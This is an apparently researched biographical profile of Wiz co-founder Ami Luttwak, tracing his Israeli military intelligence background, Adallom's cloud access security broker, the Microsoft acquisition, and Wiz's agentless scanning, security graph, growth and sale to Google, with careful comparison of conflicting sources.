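# Ami Luttwak: a career from Adallom and Microsoft to Wiz

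## Military service, studies and meeting the other founders

Ami Luttwak is an Israeli security engineer who co-founded Adallom and Wiz and has been chief technology officer (CTO) of both. He started out in military intelligence. Adallom started in 2012, and after Microsoft bought it in 2015, Luttwak became CTO of Microsoft's Cloud Security Group. In 2020 he founded Wiz with three friends from the army, Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica and Roy Reznik. Google acquired Wiz for $32 billion in March 2026, and Luttwak stayed on as CTO. In an interview at a conference held by the Israeli business newspaper Globes that June, published as *Wiz cofounder*, he said he still got up in the morning and took a train with the same goal as before. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's page on him, *Ami Luttwak*, he also heads Wiz Research, the team that looks for and publishes security flaws in cloud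 and AI services.

### Why renting computers made new work for security teams

Adallom protected software as a service (SaaS), which is rented software, such as email or customer-record programs, that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet. Wiz protects cloud infrastructure, which is computing power, storage and networks rented from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

A company that owns its servers can lock them in a room, connect them to the outside world at a few guarded points and install protective software on each one. These protections work less well when a company rents. With SaaS, the company's documents sit on the supplier's machines, where the company's security staff can't install anything, and an employee may open them from a laptop at home or share them with an outsider. With cloud infrastructure, the provider guards the buildings and hardware, but the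 customer decides which machines can be reached from the internet and who may read which files. A programmer can often change those settings in a minute without asking anyone. Luttwak told Konrad (2023), who profiled Wiz for Forbes, that security teams "need to take responsibility for something they don't really own". Konrad adds that a flaw in one piece of open-source code can turn up in dozens of places at once, and that even a connection nobody thought important can let an attacker in.

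Speed makes the problem worse. At a conference that Scotiabank (2025) hosted, Luttwak compared the older way of working to building inspection. An inspector can book a visit months ahead if a building takes two years to put up, but if it takes two hours, the visit comes far too late and the method fails. His interviewer pointed out that Amazon had been renting out computers since 2006 and that products to secure them were nearly ten years old, and asked why the problem had only now become urgent. Luttwak answered that security departments had treated the cloud as a side matter until most of a company's programmers worked there, and that organisations take years to change their structure.

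Luttwak sells a remedy for the split between who controls a system and who is responsible for it, so he has a commercial incentive to call the older tools obsolete. But the split is real, and people can see it without relying on a vendor's claims.

### Unit 8200, Unit 81 and Talpiot

Journalists and investors usually explain the Wiz founders by their military service, and they use three names that mean little outside Israel.

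Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence and cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence. Its soldiers intercept communications, break codes and carry out operations in computer networks. Cordey (2019), in *The Israeli Unit 8200*, a study for ETH Zurich, put its strength at at least 5,000 active-duty soldiers, which makes it the largest unit in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Screening starts in high school. Recruits then take psychometric and skills tests and have interviews, and the selectors care less about what they already know than about how quickly they learn. Cordey describes a culture with little hierarchy and considerable tolerance for risk, but warns that nobody can fully verify the public material on the unit, much of which comes from interviews with former members.

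Unit 81 is the technological unit of the Intelligence Corps. According to *Unit 81* in Calcalist, another Israeli business newspaper, the unit takes the best of the young people who complete an intensive course in offensive cyber techniques before they enlist. The military censor has let the press use the unit's name only in recent years.

Talpiot is a training programme, not a unit. Each year it picks about 50 of Israel's top-scoring maths and physics students and puts them through university during their military service, according to Lev-Ram's *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble that helped Wiz* (Fortune, 2025). Konrad adds that the cadets live in barracks on campus and train across every area of the military. They then serve in units such as Unit 81, where most of the officers who run teams are Talpiot graduates, according to Calcalist. One person can therefore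 have trained in Talpiot and then served in 8200, which matters for the conflicting stories about how the founders met.

Investors seek these people out. Doug Leone, a partner at the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, told Spitzer he knew that most successful Israeli cybersecurity founders came out of 8200. The remark appears in *With a Little Help From Their Friends*, a profile of the four that Sequoia itself published. Nadav Zafrir, who commanded 8200 when they served there, told Lev-Ram that Talpiot graduates already attract attention inside the unit, and that those who stand out among them attract more. Calcalist names Check Point, CyberArk and the navigation company Waze among the firms whose founders have military roots, and quotes Rappaport calling 8200 "the best school of entrepreneurship".

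Cordey's explanation is that soldiers get technical and leadership experience very young and that alumni trust one another afterwards. The founders relied on this trust when Sequoia offered them money for their first company, checking the firm's good faith with other 8200 alumni who had already worked with it.

It is harder to tell how much the service itself contributes. The army selects some of the country's most able teenagers before training them, so a list of successful alumni doesn't show how much of their success came from the training. Several of the people who praise the system also have a stake in it. Leone's firm invested in both Adallom and Wiz, and Zafrir ran the unit.

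### What is public about Luttwak's own service and degrees

Few facts about Luttwak's own service are public. *Ami Luttwak*, Wiz's official biography, lists two military roles, R&D team leader and group architect in the Israeli Intelligence Corps. A team leader usually runs a small group of engineers, and an architect decides how the parts of a larger system fit together, so the titles suggest that he built technology rather than analysed intelligence. Wiz gives no dates for either role and does not name his unit.

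Luttwak's military projects are not public. His friend Rappaport told Spitzer that his own team of seven won the Israel Defense Prize for a project that might save many lives, but Spitzer does not name the other six, and nothing ties the prize to Luttwak. Costica has said that the Wiz team has been in security for twenty years, "both as attackers and as defenders", but he was speaking of the group, so it is unclear which of the two Luttwak did, or when. Secrecy was part of daily life for these soldiers. On holiday in Shanghai in late 2009, Rappaport pretended to be a university student because he could not tell a stranger that he was in the Israeli army.

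The closest thing to Luttwak's own account of these years is the host's summary of a podcast conversation with him, *Cyber threats and cloud security, with Ami Luttwak, co-founder and CTO, Wiz* (Sharlin, 2022). According to the summary, Luttwak was interested in computer science while growing up, but the army made him a technology leader, keen to create new solutions. Israeli founders commonly say this about their service.

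He has two degrees from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Wiz lists a B.Sc. and an M.Sc., both in computer science. The Org's *Ami Luttwak*, a profile on a site that publishes companies' organisation charts, lists the same master's degree but gives the first degree as a B.Sc. in physics, mathematics and computer science. The two versions are compatible, since a company biography may shorten a combined degree to the subject customers care about. Neither source gives a year for either degree.

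### How the four met

Costica gives the most precise account of how the team met. He said in an April 2024 interview with Globes, *Overnight success twenty years in the making*, that they met on a bus to the IDF recruitment office on 16 July 2001. Calcalist's *From IDF Intelligence to a $32B Google deal* quotes him saying much the same, but with the month and not the day. The year is also consistent with Index Ventures' *Catching up with Wiz*, in which another of the company's investors wrote in August 2023 that Luttwak and Rappaport had met in the army 22 years earlier.

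It is less clear who was on the bus. Taken literally, Costica's "we" covers all four founders. Lev-Ram puts only Rappaport, Costica and Luttwak on it, on their first day of service. In this version, all three joined Talpiot and met Reznik later, in 8200. (A photo caption in the same article has all four meeting in the unit.) Konrad doesn't mention the bus and writes that Rappaport got to know Costica in Talpiot, when Costica saved him from failing a dormitory inspection, and that the two later served with Luttwak and Reznik in 8200.

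Spitzer gives yet another version, in which Rappaport and Costica became friends in Talpiot and reunited with Luttwak and Reznik at the Hebrew University in the autumn of 2002. Spitzer calls Luttwak and Reznik alumni of the same military programme.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Two recruits could share a bus in July and become friends over a dormitory inspection months later. Luttwak was probably in Talpiot, though the claim rests on Lev-Ram and Spitzer. Konrad's Forbes article places only Rappaport and Costica there, but does not deny that Luttwak was too. Luttwak's first degree, in physics, mathematics and computer science, would suit a programme that recruits the best maths and physics students, although plenty of people study those subjects without joining it. His Wiz biography does not mention Talpiot, which seems odd for so valuable a credential, but it does not mention 8200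 either. The case for Reznik is weaker, because only Spitzer places him in Talpiot and Lev-Ram's account suggests he was not there.

Spitzer's dates need care. The profile says the four were first-year students in the autumn of 2002, but it also says that in late 2009 Rappaport was seven years past his graduation, which would mean he finished university in the year he started. If the bus ride was in July 2001 and the cadets went to campus that autumn, the profile puts the reunion a year too late. Spitzer also describes Rappaport as the middle child of five, while Calcalist's article calls him an only child, so at least one of them got a basic fact wrong. Sequoia was writing about founders it had backed twice. Neither source is strong enough to settle a disputed point by itself.

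The evidence for 8200 is much better. Lev-Ram and Konrad both place all four founders in the unit, and Costica says that their work together started there. Globes' *התא״ל שמציג* (2026), an interview in Hebrew with the retired brigadier general Dror Kashti, also reports that he served in 8200 alongside the Wiz founders. Kashti now runs Sweet, a start-up that competes with Wiz, and has little to gain from embellishing its founders' history.

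There is no firm evidence that Luttwak served in Unit 81. Calcalist writes that the four founders served "in Units 8200 and 81" without saying who served where, and Konrad mentions a move to Unit 81 only for Rappaport.

Costica's frequent claim that the four have worked together ever since the bus is only loosely true. He spent part of 2009 on a posting in Singapore, and Rappaport finished his service in 2010 and joined the consulting firm McKinsey. Costica told Globes that they really became a working team at Adallom. In the same interview he said that Rappaport leaned towards the business, Reznik towards operations and development, he himself towards the product, and Luttwak towards hard technological problems.

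The date of Luttwak's discharge is not public either, but it was almost certainly no later than 2012. Lev-Ram writes that all four had left the military by then, while Spitzer writes that Costica was still finishing his service that summer. Both say the friends were ready to start a company, and according to Spitzer, Luttwak made the first move by going to Rappaport and proposing that they build something of their own.

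## Adallom and the Microsoft years, 2012 to 2020

### A company without an idea

Rappaport accepted Luttwak's proposal to start a company, and Reznik joined them in the summer of 2012. According to Spitzer, they made Rappaport chief executive because of his consulting experience, while Luttwak became CTO and Reznik ran research and development. They gave themselves a year to start something, and after a few months they still had no product in mind.

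One early plan was security for SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents. They chose it almost entirely because SharePoint was the biggest product of its kind. They dropped the plan and spent the following months proposing and rejecting others. Rappaport told Spitzer that he would fall asleep with an idea and pitch it to the others the next day, and they would reject it, and he knew they were right.

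Investors were interested anyway. Gili Raanan, then Sequoia's partner in Israel, kept phoning Rappaport, who avoided him because he believed that venture capital firms replace founders with professional managers. Rappaport finally agreed to a meeting but didn't turn up. Raanan told Calcalist that Luttwak and Reznik came in Rappaport's place. Spitzer mentions only the missed appointment, as does *7 lessons from reaching a $1.7 billion valuation in just one year* (Rappaport, 2021), an essay about both companies. The account of Luttwak's part in winning over Sequoia therefore depends on the memory of Raanan, who, unlike Rappaport, was at the meeting.

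Rappaport attended the next meeting, with Doug Leone and other Sequoia partners. He described the team and the market but deliberately left out any business plan. Sequoia offered $5 million the next day. Raanan told him that the presentation had been terrible and the idea was no good, but that he wanted to back the team, and by his account they signed the deal on a napkin at a petrol station. The final sum may have been a little smaller, as Globes' *Content security co Adallom raises $4.5m* (2012) put the round at $4.5 million, including money from a second investor, the Israeli entrepreneur Zohar Zisapel.

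The founders then looked for a problem to solve. Sequoia introduced them to heads of data security, and in the first weeks they saw nearly seven companies a day. They learned that large organisations used a huge number of cloud applications, and that security staff often didn't know which ones were in use or what data they held. Adallom developed its product in response. In December 2012 Globes still described Adallom as a "content security" start-up that promised safe document sharing, which sounds closer to the SharePoint plan.

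Sources disagree about when Adallom began, possibly because of the change of direction. Globes gave 2011 in that first report and 2012 in later ones, Microsoft (2015) gave 2012, and Rappaport's essay gives 2013. Adallom had raised money by 12 December 2012, so 2013 is too late for the company's founding. But in a statement quoted in Globes' *Microsoft finally confirms Adallom acquisition* (2015), Rappaport wrote that Adallom had started two and a half years earlier, when he, Luttwak and Reznik saw a chance to protect data in cloud applications. That would be early 2013, which is probably when they had the idea rather than when they founded the company.

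Sources also differ on whether Costica was a founder. Rappaport's essay lists four founders, as does *How the Wiz cofounders turned a longstanding friendship into a revolutionary cybersecurity* (2023), by the Wiz investor Insight Partners. The reports from 2012 to 2015 name only Rappaport, Luttwak and Reznik, and Spitzer writes that Costica joined them later as vice president of product. The earlier sources are more convincing, because nobody then had a reason to leave Costica out. After 2020, when all four had founded Wiz, it was easy to describe them all as founders of Adallom too.

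### How a cloud access security broker works

Adallom launched its service in November 2013. It was a cloud access security broker (CASB), a product that monitors and controls how an organisation's staff use SaaS applications. Two patents that name Luttwak among five inventors describe the design most fully. Adallom applied for the first, *Cloud service security broker and proxy*, in 2014, and the patent office granted it in 2016 (Cohen, Moysi and colleagues, 2016). Its continuation, *Method and system for protecting cloud-based applications executed in a cloud computing*, went to Microsoft (Cohen, Luttwak and colleagues, 2018). Patents usually cover more than a company builds, but CRN's *SaaS Vendor Adallom Launches Cloud Security Auditing Services* reported at the launch what customers could buy.

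Adallom's service was a reverse proxy, a server that sits between the users and an application and relays the traffic in both directions. The difficulty is getting people to go through it, since an employee may be using a laptop that the company doesn't control. Cohen and colleagues solve this at the login. Many SaaS applications let a customer hand the checking of identities to a separate service, and the company names the proxy as that service. Suppose an employee opens Salesforce, an application for customer records:

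1. Salesforce sends her to the proxy to log in.
2. The proxy asks the company's usual login system to check her password.
3. If the password is right, the proxy connects her to Salesforce by a route that runs through itself.

She installs nothing, a point Rappaport stressed to CRN.

The proxy then has to keep her on that route. The pages Salesforce returns are full of links straight back to Salesforce, so the proxy adds its own domain name to the end of each address. Modern pages also create links while they run in the browser, so the proxy has to alter the page's code too. To stop her from going to Salesforce directly, the proxy can encrypt the login cookie, the small file that shows Salesforce that the browser has already logged in, so that it works only through the proxy. The company can also set Salesforce to refuse connections that don't come through the proxy.

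Because traffic passes through the proxy, it can record the user's identity, device, browser and location, and the time of access. It also records the user's requests, the application's responses and how much data moves. Adallom's customers saw a version of this information on a dashboard that combined logins, devices, locations and activity, according to Help Net Security's *Adallom unveils SaaS enterprise security solution*.

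The system learns from these records what is normal for each person, including their usual locations, working hours, devices and pace of work. It then looks for departures from that norm, such as an action that happens far more often than the user's history predicts. Two ordinary actions may be suspicious in sequence, as when somebody logs in and immediately starts moving files out. The system can also look for patterns over a longer period. In the patent, the results feed into a risk score, a weighted combination of several measured risks. Some of these concern the application more than the user, such as whether it encrypts stored data and whether attackers have breached it before.

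Because the proxy carries the traffic, it can do more than send an alert when the score is high. Cohen and colleagues list blocking access, suspending the user, removing permissions and disabling some of the application's functions. The proxy can also show a document on screen instead of letting the user download it.

One drawback of the design is that nobody can work if the proxy fails. The patent therefore includes an option to send users directly to the application in an emergency, which keeps the business running but unmonitored. The system could also raise false alarms. The inventors proposed testing it on a mock organisation with planted attacks, to count false alarms and missed attacks. Some customers disliked proxies, and Adallom sold them a version to run on a server. CRN named a competitor, SkyHigh Networks, that also used a reverse proxy.

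### A stolen password and a real theft

Suppose a salesperson in Tel Aviv opens about forty customer records a day, always from the same laptop. A thief in San Francisco tricks her into typing her password into a fake page, then logs in as her. The login system accepts the correct password, but the proxy records an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar city. If she is working at that moment, the intrusion is easy to detect. Rappaport told CRN that the software would raise an immediate alert if one user tried to open documents from Tel Aviv and San Francisco at the same time, unless the company allowed shared accounts.

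If she is asleep, the evidence is weaker, because a salesperson on a business trip with a borrowed computer would look much the same. The company might choose to receive an alert and let the session continue. Then the thief starts copying the customer list, hundreds of records in a few seconds. That is far above her usual pace and comes straight after a strange login, so the proxy can end the session or block the downloads, though the thief keeps any records already downloaded.

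In February 2014, Adallom described a real case that resembles this one, though the thief did not need a password. Information Security Buzz reproduced the post by Adallom Labs, the company's research team. Adallom's product alerted a customer's security team after one user performed hundreds of "view" operations on Salesforce within seconds. It looked like a salesperson copying the contact list, which Adallom's staff saw often enough to call "rolodexing", but the employee knew nothing about it and the work computer was clean.

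Adallom's logs showed that the activity came from a different machine, used mostly at night and at weekends. It was a family computer running Windows XP that the employee sometimes used to catch up on work. It was infected with Zeus, malware that criminals normally use to rob bank accounts. Somebody had reconfigured this version to wait for a Salesforce login and then copy everything the user could see.

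The case supports Adallom's argument for watching behaviour. The login was genuine and the employee regularly used the computer, so a check on passwords or devices would probably have found nothing wrong. The program was detected only because of its speed. But the case is evidence only that watching behaviour can detect such a program, not that it can prevent data from being copied, because investigators found a folder on the computer with all the information from the company's account.

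Adallom was also the only source for the story and had a product to sell. Salesforce told the press it had no evidence of the malware, according to The Register's *ZeuS KICKS that SaaS* (2014). The dates are also a little odd. The February post dates the alert to "a few weeks ago", but Rappaport had told CRN the previous November about a Zeus variant that copied data from an unnamed SaaS application. He may have meant an earlier infection, or Adallom may have made an old case sound recent.

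Luttwak spoke for the company about the attack. Interviewed for *New Zeus Variant Targets Salesforce.com* (Prince, 2014), he said the core problem was that "security teams do not feel accountable for the security of SaaS applications". Nine years later he made nearly the same complaint to Konrad about cloud infrastructure.

He also led a class for Black Hat, a security conference, with members of Adallom Labs. The class page describes him as a Talpiot graduate who had been an R&D leader and section CTO in 8200. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this is better evidence of his time in Talpiot than the later magazine profiles.

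### The flaw that Noam Liran found

Noam Liran, Adallom's chief software architect, made the company's best-documented discovery, a flaw in how Office 2013 handled authentication tokens. Online services use these tokens to recognize users who have already logged in. When a user opened a document from a malicious website, the site could send back a specially made response and obtain the user's token. According to BetaNews' *'Perfect Crime' vulnerability uncovered in Office 2013*, the attacker could then get into a SharePoint site remotely without setting off any alert. Liran called the attack an "ice dagger", a weapon that leaves no trace, and said it had taken his team and Microsoft's security staff months to piece together.

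Microsoft fixed the flaw in December 2013, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2013-5054* (2013), confirms independently of Adallom that attackers had already exploited it that year. In a conference talk the following March, *Vulnerability Classification in the SaaS Era*, Liran (2014) argued more broadly that the industry's criteria for classifying flaws came from desktop and server computing and were inadequate for SaaS.

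### The sale to Microsoft

Microsoft and Adallom were working on a commercial partnership when Microsoft offered to buy the company. Rappaport writes that he took the call in a Las Vegas hotel corridor and said no, and that Microsoft then raised its offer several times. The news leaked in July 2015, and Adallom's staff learned of the deal from the headlines. Globes' *Microsoft buys Israeli cloud security co Adallom for $320m* gave the price that almost every later account repeats, and noted that Adallom had raised $49.5 million.

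Microsoft confirmed the purchase on 8 September 2015 but never disclosed the price. Darrow (2015), in *Microsoft finalizes Adallom deal at last*, cited two sources who disagreed about it. One said Microsoft was paying $250 million, which could rise to $320 million if Adallom met certain targets. The other said $250 million was the whole price. Globes reported a range of $250 million to $320 million when Microsoft confirmed the deal. The famous $320 million figure is therefore best read as the most Microsoft may have paid.

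In April 2016 Microsoft released the product as Microsoft Cloud App Security. It still covered other companies' applications, including Box, Dropbox and Salesforce, and still worked by redirecting traffic through a server, according to Directions on Microsoft's *New Services Secure Cloud Applications* (2016). Microsoft renamed it Defender for Cloud Apps in November 2021, after the founders had left.

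Luttwak told Insight Partners that the move meant removing "maybe 75% of the features" so that the rest could work at Microsoft's scale. According to the article, the product eventually reached 100 million users. He explained that a start-up tends to add whatever the next customer asks for, whereas at Microsoft the question was whether anyone could install and use the product. He later called Wiz a "scalable startup", meaning a small company that builds from the beginning for ten or a hundred times its current load.

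### CTO of the Cloud Security Group

After the sale, the Adallom team ran Microsoft's new Cloud Security Group, with Luttwak as its CTO. Two years later, Rappaport also became head of Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel. According to Wiz's biography of Luttwak, his work included leading product innovation for the centre and "overseeing acquisitions and incubation projects" for three products. In an incubation project, a small team tries out an idea inside a large company before the company commits to it.

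Azure Security Center checked customers' servers and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for weak settings and signs of attack. Azure Sentinel gathered security data from users, devices, applications and infrastructure into one place, where analysts could search it and investigate incidents. Azure Advanced Threat Protection monitored a company's login systems for stolen or misused identities.

Overseeing acquisitions and trial projects for a product is not the same as designing it, and the biography's claim comes from the company Luttwak now helps to run. Microsoft had already announced its purchase of Aorato, an Israeli company that specialised in protecting identities, when it bought Adallom, so Luttwak had no hand in the Aorato acquisition. *Microsoft Unveils 'Azure Sentinel' and 'Threat Experts' for Security* (Bekker, 2019) reports a briefing at which Ann Johnson, a Microsoft vice president,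 said that Microsoft had built Sentinel from scratch with industry partners. If she was right, Sentinel did not come from an acquisition, and any part Luttwak had in it was probably through the trial projects.

Luttwak told Insight Partners that Microsoft "didn't have any security sales" when the founders arrived and was selling around $1 billion a year when they left. Rappaport wrote in his essay that the business grew from zero to $1.5 billion. Neither says which products he is counting.

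The starting point of zero can't be literally true. Microsoft said when it announced the purchase that Adallom would complement security products it already offered, including Advanced Threat Analytics, and Adallom had paying customers of its own. The end point is more plausible, but it probably doesn't refer to Adallom's product alone. One of Darrow's sources said Microsoft wanted assurance that Adallom could become a $10-million-a-year business, a hundredth of Luttwak's figure. Rappaport himself attributes the growth partly to further acquisitions. The founders probably helped build a very large business, but so did many others at Microsoft, and the figures don't show how much the founders contributed.

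### Why they left

Rappaport had promised to stay for two years, but he and Luttwak stayed for more than four, and both speak warmly of the time. The main reason they give for leaving is that they wanted to protect customers who use several clouds at once. A company might run some systems on Azure and others on Amazon's cloud, and its security team has to protect both. Rappaport told Insight Partners that they wanted to go beyond Azure and build the "Switzerland" of cloud security, a supplier that favours no cloud provider.

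It is hard for Microsoft to be a neutral security vendor, since it competes with Amazon and Google for the same customers. Still, its security products did work with other companies' technology. Cloud App Security covered rival SaaS applications, and *Announcing new cloud-based technology to empower cyber defenders* (2019) advertised Sentinel's ability to analyse data from other vendors' security products. The founders' objection makes most sense for cloud infrastructure, where a Microsoft tool that worked equally well on Amazon's cloud would remove one reason to choose Azure.

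The explanation may also have become simpler over time. Spitzer writes that the four left intending to build something in network security and turned to the cloud only after talking to customers. If so, working across several clouds can't have been their whole plan when they resigned.

Luttwak gave a less specific explanation, telling Insight Partners that they wanted to start something completely new and "try to disrupt an existing market". Adallom, by contrast, had spent years and considerable money persuading companies that they had a problem with SaaS. By early 2020, when the four left Microsoft, companies were already buying cloud security, and Luttwak thought none of the products worked.

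## Founding Wiz and selling it to Google, 2020 to 2026

### A plan that customers liked but didn't understand

The founders first called their new company Beyond Networks and planned to build a network product. Costica told Globes that they wanted to connect a customer's networks across different clouds, while Lev-Ram describes a tool for securing those networks. Insight Partners dates the start to January 2020, but Rappaport and Costica both say March. January fits the funding dates better, because Spitzer reports that Sequoia and Cyberstarts, a venture firm founded by Gili Raanan, invested in February. Luttwak told Insight Partners that the founders had around $20 million from day one, which he found "pretty scary". People would also compare the new company with Adallom.

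The pandemic began a few weeks later. The founders rented two rooms in Tel Aviv and kept the smaller one for calls. They feared they had picked the worst moment, but security chiefs who would once have taken weeks to reach could now talk within days or even hours. Costica says the team asked more than 100 potential customers about the plan, and he heard nobody call it a bad idea. But when the founders asked where the customers would install such a product and which of their teams would run it, they found that the people who had praised the idea didn't understand it or know what they had in their own clouds. Raaz Herzberg, an early colleague who later became Wiz's marketing chief, told the founders that she didn't understand the problem either.

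At least one customer was blunter than Costica remembers. Stephen Ward, then head of security at Home Depot, told Lev-Ram that he "looked them straight in the face" and called it a bad idea. He already paid for too many security products and wanted one that could replace several. Lev-Ram dates this meeting to the autumn of 2020, but it probably took place earlier, because Spitzer says the new product existed by October.

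Luttwak told Insight Partners that the founders changed their plan after talking with many teams. They concluded that "the entire operating model of how you do security needs to change", though no particular feature was broken. According to The American Bazaar, he said security had to become as intuitive as an iPhone so that any developer could use it. No source credits the change of plan to one founder.

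The founders were entering a crowded market. Rappaport called it "the suicide plan" because rivals had years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars behind them. But most rivals sold a separate product for each kind of cloud technology, and the founders wanted a single product that covered them all. They named the company Wiz, partly because such a generic name would still fit if they changed plans again.

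### Scanning without installing anything

Companies usually inspected a server by installing an agent, a small program that runs on the machine and reports what it finds. A company with a hundred servers had to install it a hundred times, often with permission from several teams. Scott Piper, a Wiz researcher, says in Index Ventures' *Cloud Captains* that large companies often don't know which servers they have. Nobody installs an agent on a forgotten server, and probably nobody updates its software either.

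Agentless scanning avoids this by going through the cloud provider, which has a list of everything the customer rents and can copy the disk of a rented server. Wiz's *Agentless Scanning Best Practices* describes roughly these steps:

1. The customer creates an account for the scanner, with permission to read settings across its cloud environment. One connection per provider is enough.
2. Through the provider's programming interfaces, the scanner lists the servers, databases and other resources. It also reads their settings, including which ones accept connections from the internet and who has permission to use them.
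3. The scanner has the provider take a snapshot of a server's disk, which is a copy of its contents at one moment. It examines the copy on a separate machine, looking for software with known flaws, malware, and passwords or keys that somebody left in a file.
4. It keeps the findings and deletes the copy.

The scanner can also read the provider's network logs. According to Wiz's *Understanding agentless vs agent-based scanning*, the logs show which machines connected to each other but not what they sent.

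Wiz often calls this access read-only, which is true for settings but not for disks. In its instructions for Amazon's cloud, Wiz asks for permission to create and delete snapshots and to decrypt encrypted disks. Customers therefore have to trust Wiz with the ability to copy their data. Those who would rather not can use a Wiz scanner that runs inside their cloud account and sends back only the results, with sensitive data removed.

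Bogomil Balkansky, a partner at Sequoia, told Spitzer that with this method a new customer began to see problems in about 15 minutes, which made for good sales demonstrations. The method also covers servers that are switched off.

The main drawback is that a snapshot doesn't show activity, so scanning one is better for finding weaknesses an attacker could exploit than for detecting an attack in progress. If an attacker breaks into a server at noon, runs a program that exists only in memory, and leaves an hour later, a snapshot taken at midnight may contain no trace of the program. An agent could have detected the program when it started and perhaps stopped it. Wiz concedes that agentless scanning can't detect running programs, inspect memory, or block an attack.

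In 2023, Wiz added the Runtime Sensor, optional software that runs on customers' machines and monitors them continuously. Wiz says the sensor is lighter than many older agents, but it is still an agent. The company now recommends scanning everything without agents and putting sensors on the most important systems, such as payment systems and production databases.

Spitzer gives Wiz too much credit by writing that it "pioneered" the agentless approach. Contrary Research's *Wiz* (2024) lists a competitor, Orca Security, that began in 2019 and also works without an agent on each machine. Microsoft also sells agentless scanning in Defender for Cloud, which takes snapshots of disks and analyses them away from the running machine, according to Microsoft's *Agentless machine scanning*.

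### The security graph

A scan of a large company can produce thousands of findings, far more than its staff can fix. Luttwak wrote about this problem in *The World is a graph*, a guest post on Amazon's database blog with Brad Bebee, who ran Amazon's graph database, Neptune. They argue that nobody can patch everything, so what matters is how quickly a company can fix its most critical risks. These usually come from a "toxic combination" of weaknesses, they write, and finding one requires knowing how the weaknesses connect.

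Wiz stores these connections in its security graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points can be servers, flaws, databases or identities, which are the accounts that people or programs use to access other parts of the cloud. Each line is a relationship, such as "can connect to" or "has permission to read".

As an illustration, imagine an online shop whose tools have produced three findings about one server:

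- The server accepts connections from the internet, as web servers have to.
- It runs software with a known flaw that lets an outsider run commands on it. The shop has 400 machines with this flaw, and outsiders can't reach most of them.
- The server's identity can read the customer database, because the shop's website has to show people their orders.

With separate tools, these findings might go to three teams, and each team could reasonably treat its own finding as moderate. The network team would see an ordinary web server, the updates team would have 399 other machines to worry about, and the database team would see a permission the website needs.

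In the graph, the three findings form a path from the internet to the server, then to the server's identity, and then to the database. Without a password, an attacker can send the server a request that exploits the flaw, run commands there, and read the customer records using the permission the server already has.

The shop can now search for every server that outsiders can reach, that has the flaw, and whose identity can read customer data. If two of its 400 servers match, the staff know where to start. They can break the path by doing any one of three things: blocking the connection, fixing the software or removing the permission. If the software fix needs a week of testing, they can restrict the connection that afternoon.

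The graph shows only that an attacker could take the path. The shop needs logs or a sensor to find out whether anyone has. If the scanner doesn't recognise a flaw, the path won't appear.

As far as the sources show, the idea for the graph came from an early Wiz engineer, not Luttwak. Spitzer credits the engineer, whom he doesn't name, with drawing the connections between systems and weaknesses. Rappaport noticed the drawing on the engineer's monitor as he walked past and asked what it was.

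Wiz stores its graph in Neptune, a graph database it rents from Amazon, instead of running its own. Luttwak told Index Ventures that this let Wiz build the largest graph of its kind without needing 50 engineers. AWS's *Reimagining cloud security using Amazon Neptune graph database with Wiz* puts the graph's size at hundreds of billions of relationships. Costica told Globes that competitors would find the graph very difficult to copy. Since they can rent Neptune too, the hard part is probably collecting the right information from each cloud and working out how it connects.

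### How fast Wiz grew

Wiz had a product by October 2020 and $3 million in sales by the end of that year. Many of the later figures are annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions, whereas revenue is what a company earned over a past period. If a customer signs up on 1 December for $1.2 million a year, ARR rises by $1.2 million at once, but that year's revenue rises by only $100,000. For a company growing as fast as Wiz, ARR is therefore well above the past year's revenue. Press reports often confuse the two. For example, Globes called Wiz's $350 million of ARR "annual revenue" in the introduction to its interview with Costica.

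The dates and amounts below come mainly from Spitzer, Contrary Research and Lev-Ram. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company when they buy part of it.

| Date | Investment and valuation | ARR |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | First investment, probably the $20 million Luttwak mentioned | |
| December 2020 | $100 million | |
| March 2021 | $130 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion | |
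| October 2021 | $250 million, at $6 billion | |
| August 2022 | | $100 million |
| February 2023 | $300 million, at $10 billion | |
| May 2023 | | $200 million |
| February 2024 | | $350 million |
| May 2024 | $1 billion, at $12 billion | |

Wiz took about two and a half years from its start in early 2020 to reach $100 million of ARR. It is often said to have done so in 18 months, faster than any software company before it, but Insight Partners explains that this figure counts from when ARR reached $1 million. By July 2025 the AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable both claimed to have reached $100 million faster, according to Konrad (2025), in *Exclusive Interview*.

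The product was only part of the reason. Companies were moving to the cloud quickly during the pandemic, and Wiz went after very large customers from the start, with a wish list it called the "Wiz 100". Rappaport asked his investors for introductions so often that Doug Leone called it a pain in the neck. Rappaport also gave Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks and a Wiz investor, a list of ten chief executives he wanted to meet. Ward, who had called the first idea bad, bought the second product for Home Depot and later invested in Wiz himself.

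A flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source code, also helped Wiz. When the flaw became public in 2021, companies urgently needed to know which of their machines contained the code. Piper, who then worked in security elsewhere, told Index Ventures that he had no time to compare products as usual and simply chose Wiz. He joined the company a year later.

### Google's two offers

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, emailed Rappaport in March 2024. Rappaport did not see the message until May, when somebody at a security conference in San Francisco told him to check his inbox. He and Costica then went to see Pichai and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Less than a month later, Lev-Ram writes, Google offered $23 billion, about twice the valuation investors had just given Wiz.

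News of the talks leaked in July, and Rappaport turned the offer down later that month. He told the staff that Wiz would aim for $1 billion in ARR and then go public. The only reasons he gave Lev-Ram for the refusal were "some natural reservations" and the speed of events. A week before the refusal, he had told a conference that the security industry was ripe for consolidation, according to Fortune (2024), so he can't have been against selling in principle.

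On 18 March 2025 Google announced that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, its largest acquisition ever. Associated Press' *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025) noted in its headline that the refusal had added $9 billion to the price. Wiz's annual recurring revenue had reached $750 million by then, according to Konrad, so Google was paying about 43 times that figure. Wiz had met neither of the goals Rappaport had set the previous summer.

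Two other things had changed besides the price. The new American administration was friendlier to mergers, and Google had agreed to pay Wiz a termination fee if the deal fell through. Lev-Ram puts the fee at $3.5 billion, while Konrad mentions a reported $3.2 billion if regulators blocked the sale. Either amount would have partly compensated Wiz for spending a year waiting on a deal that never closed.

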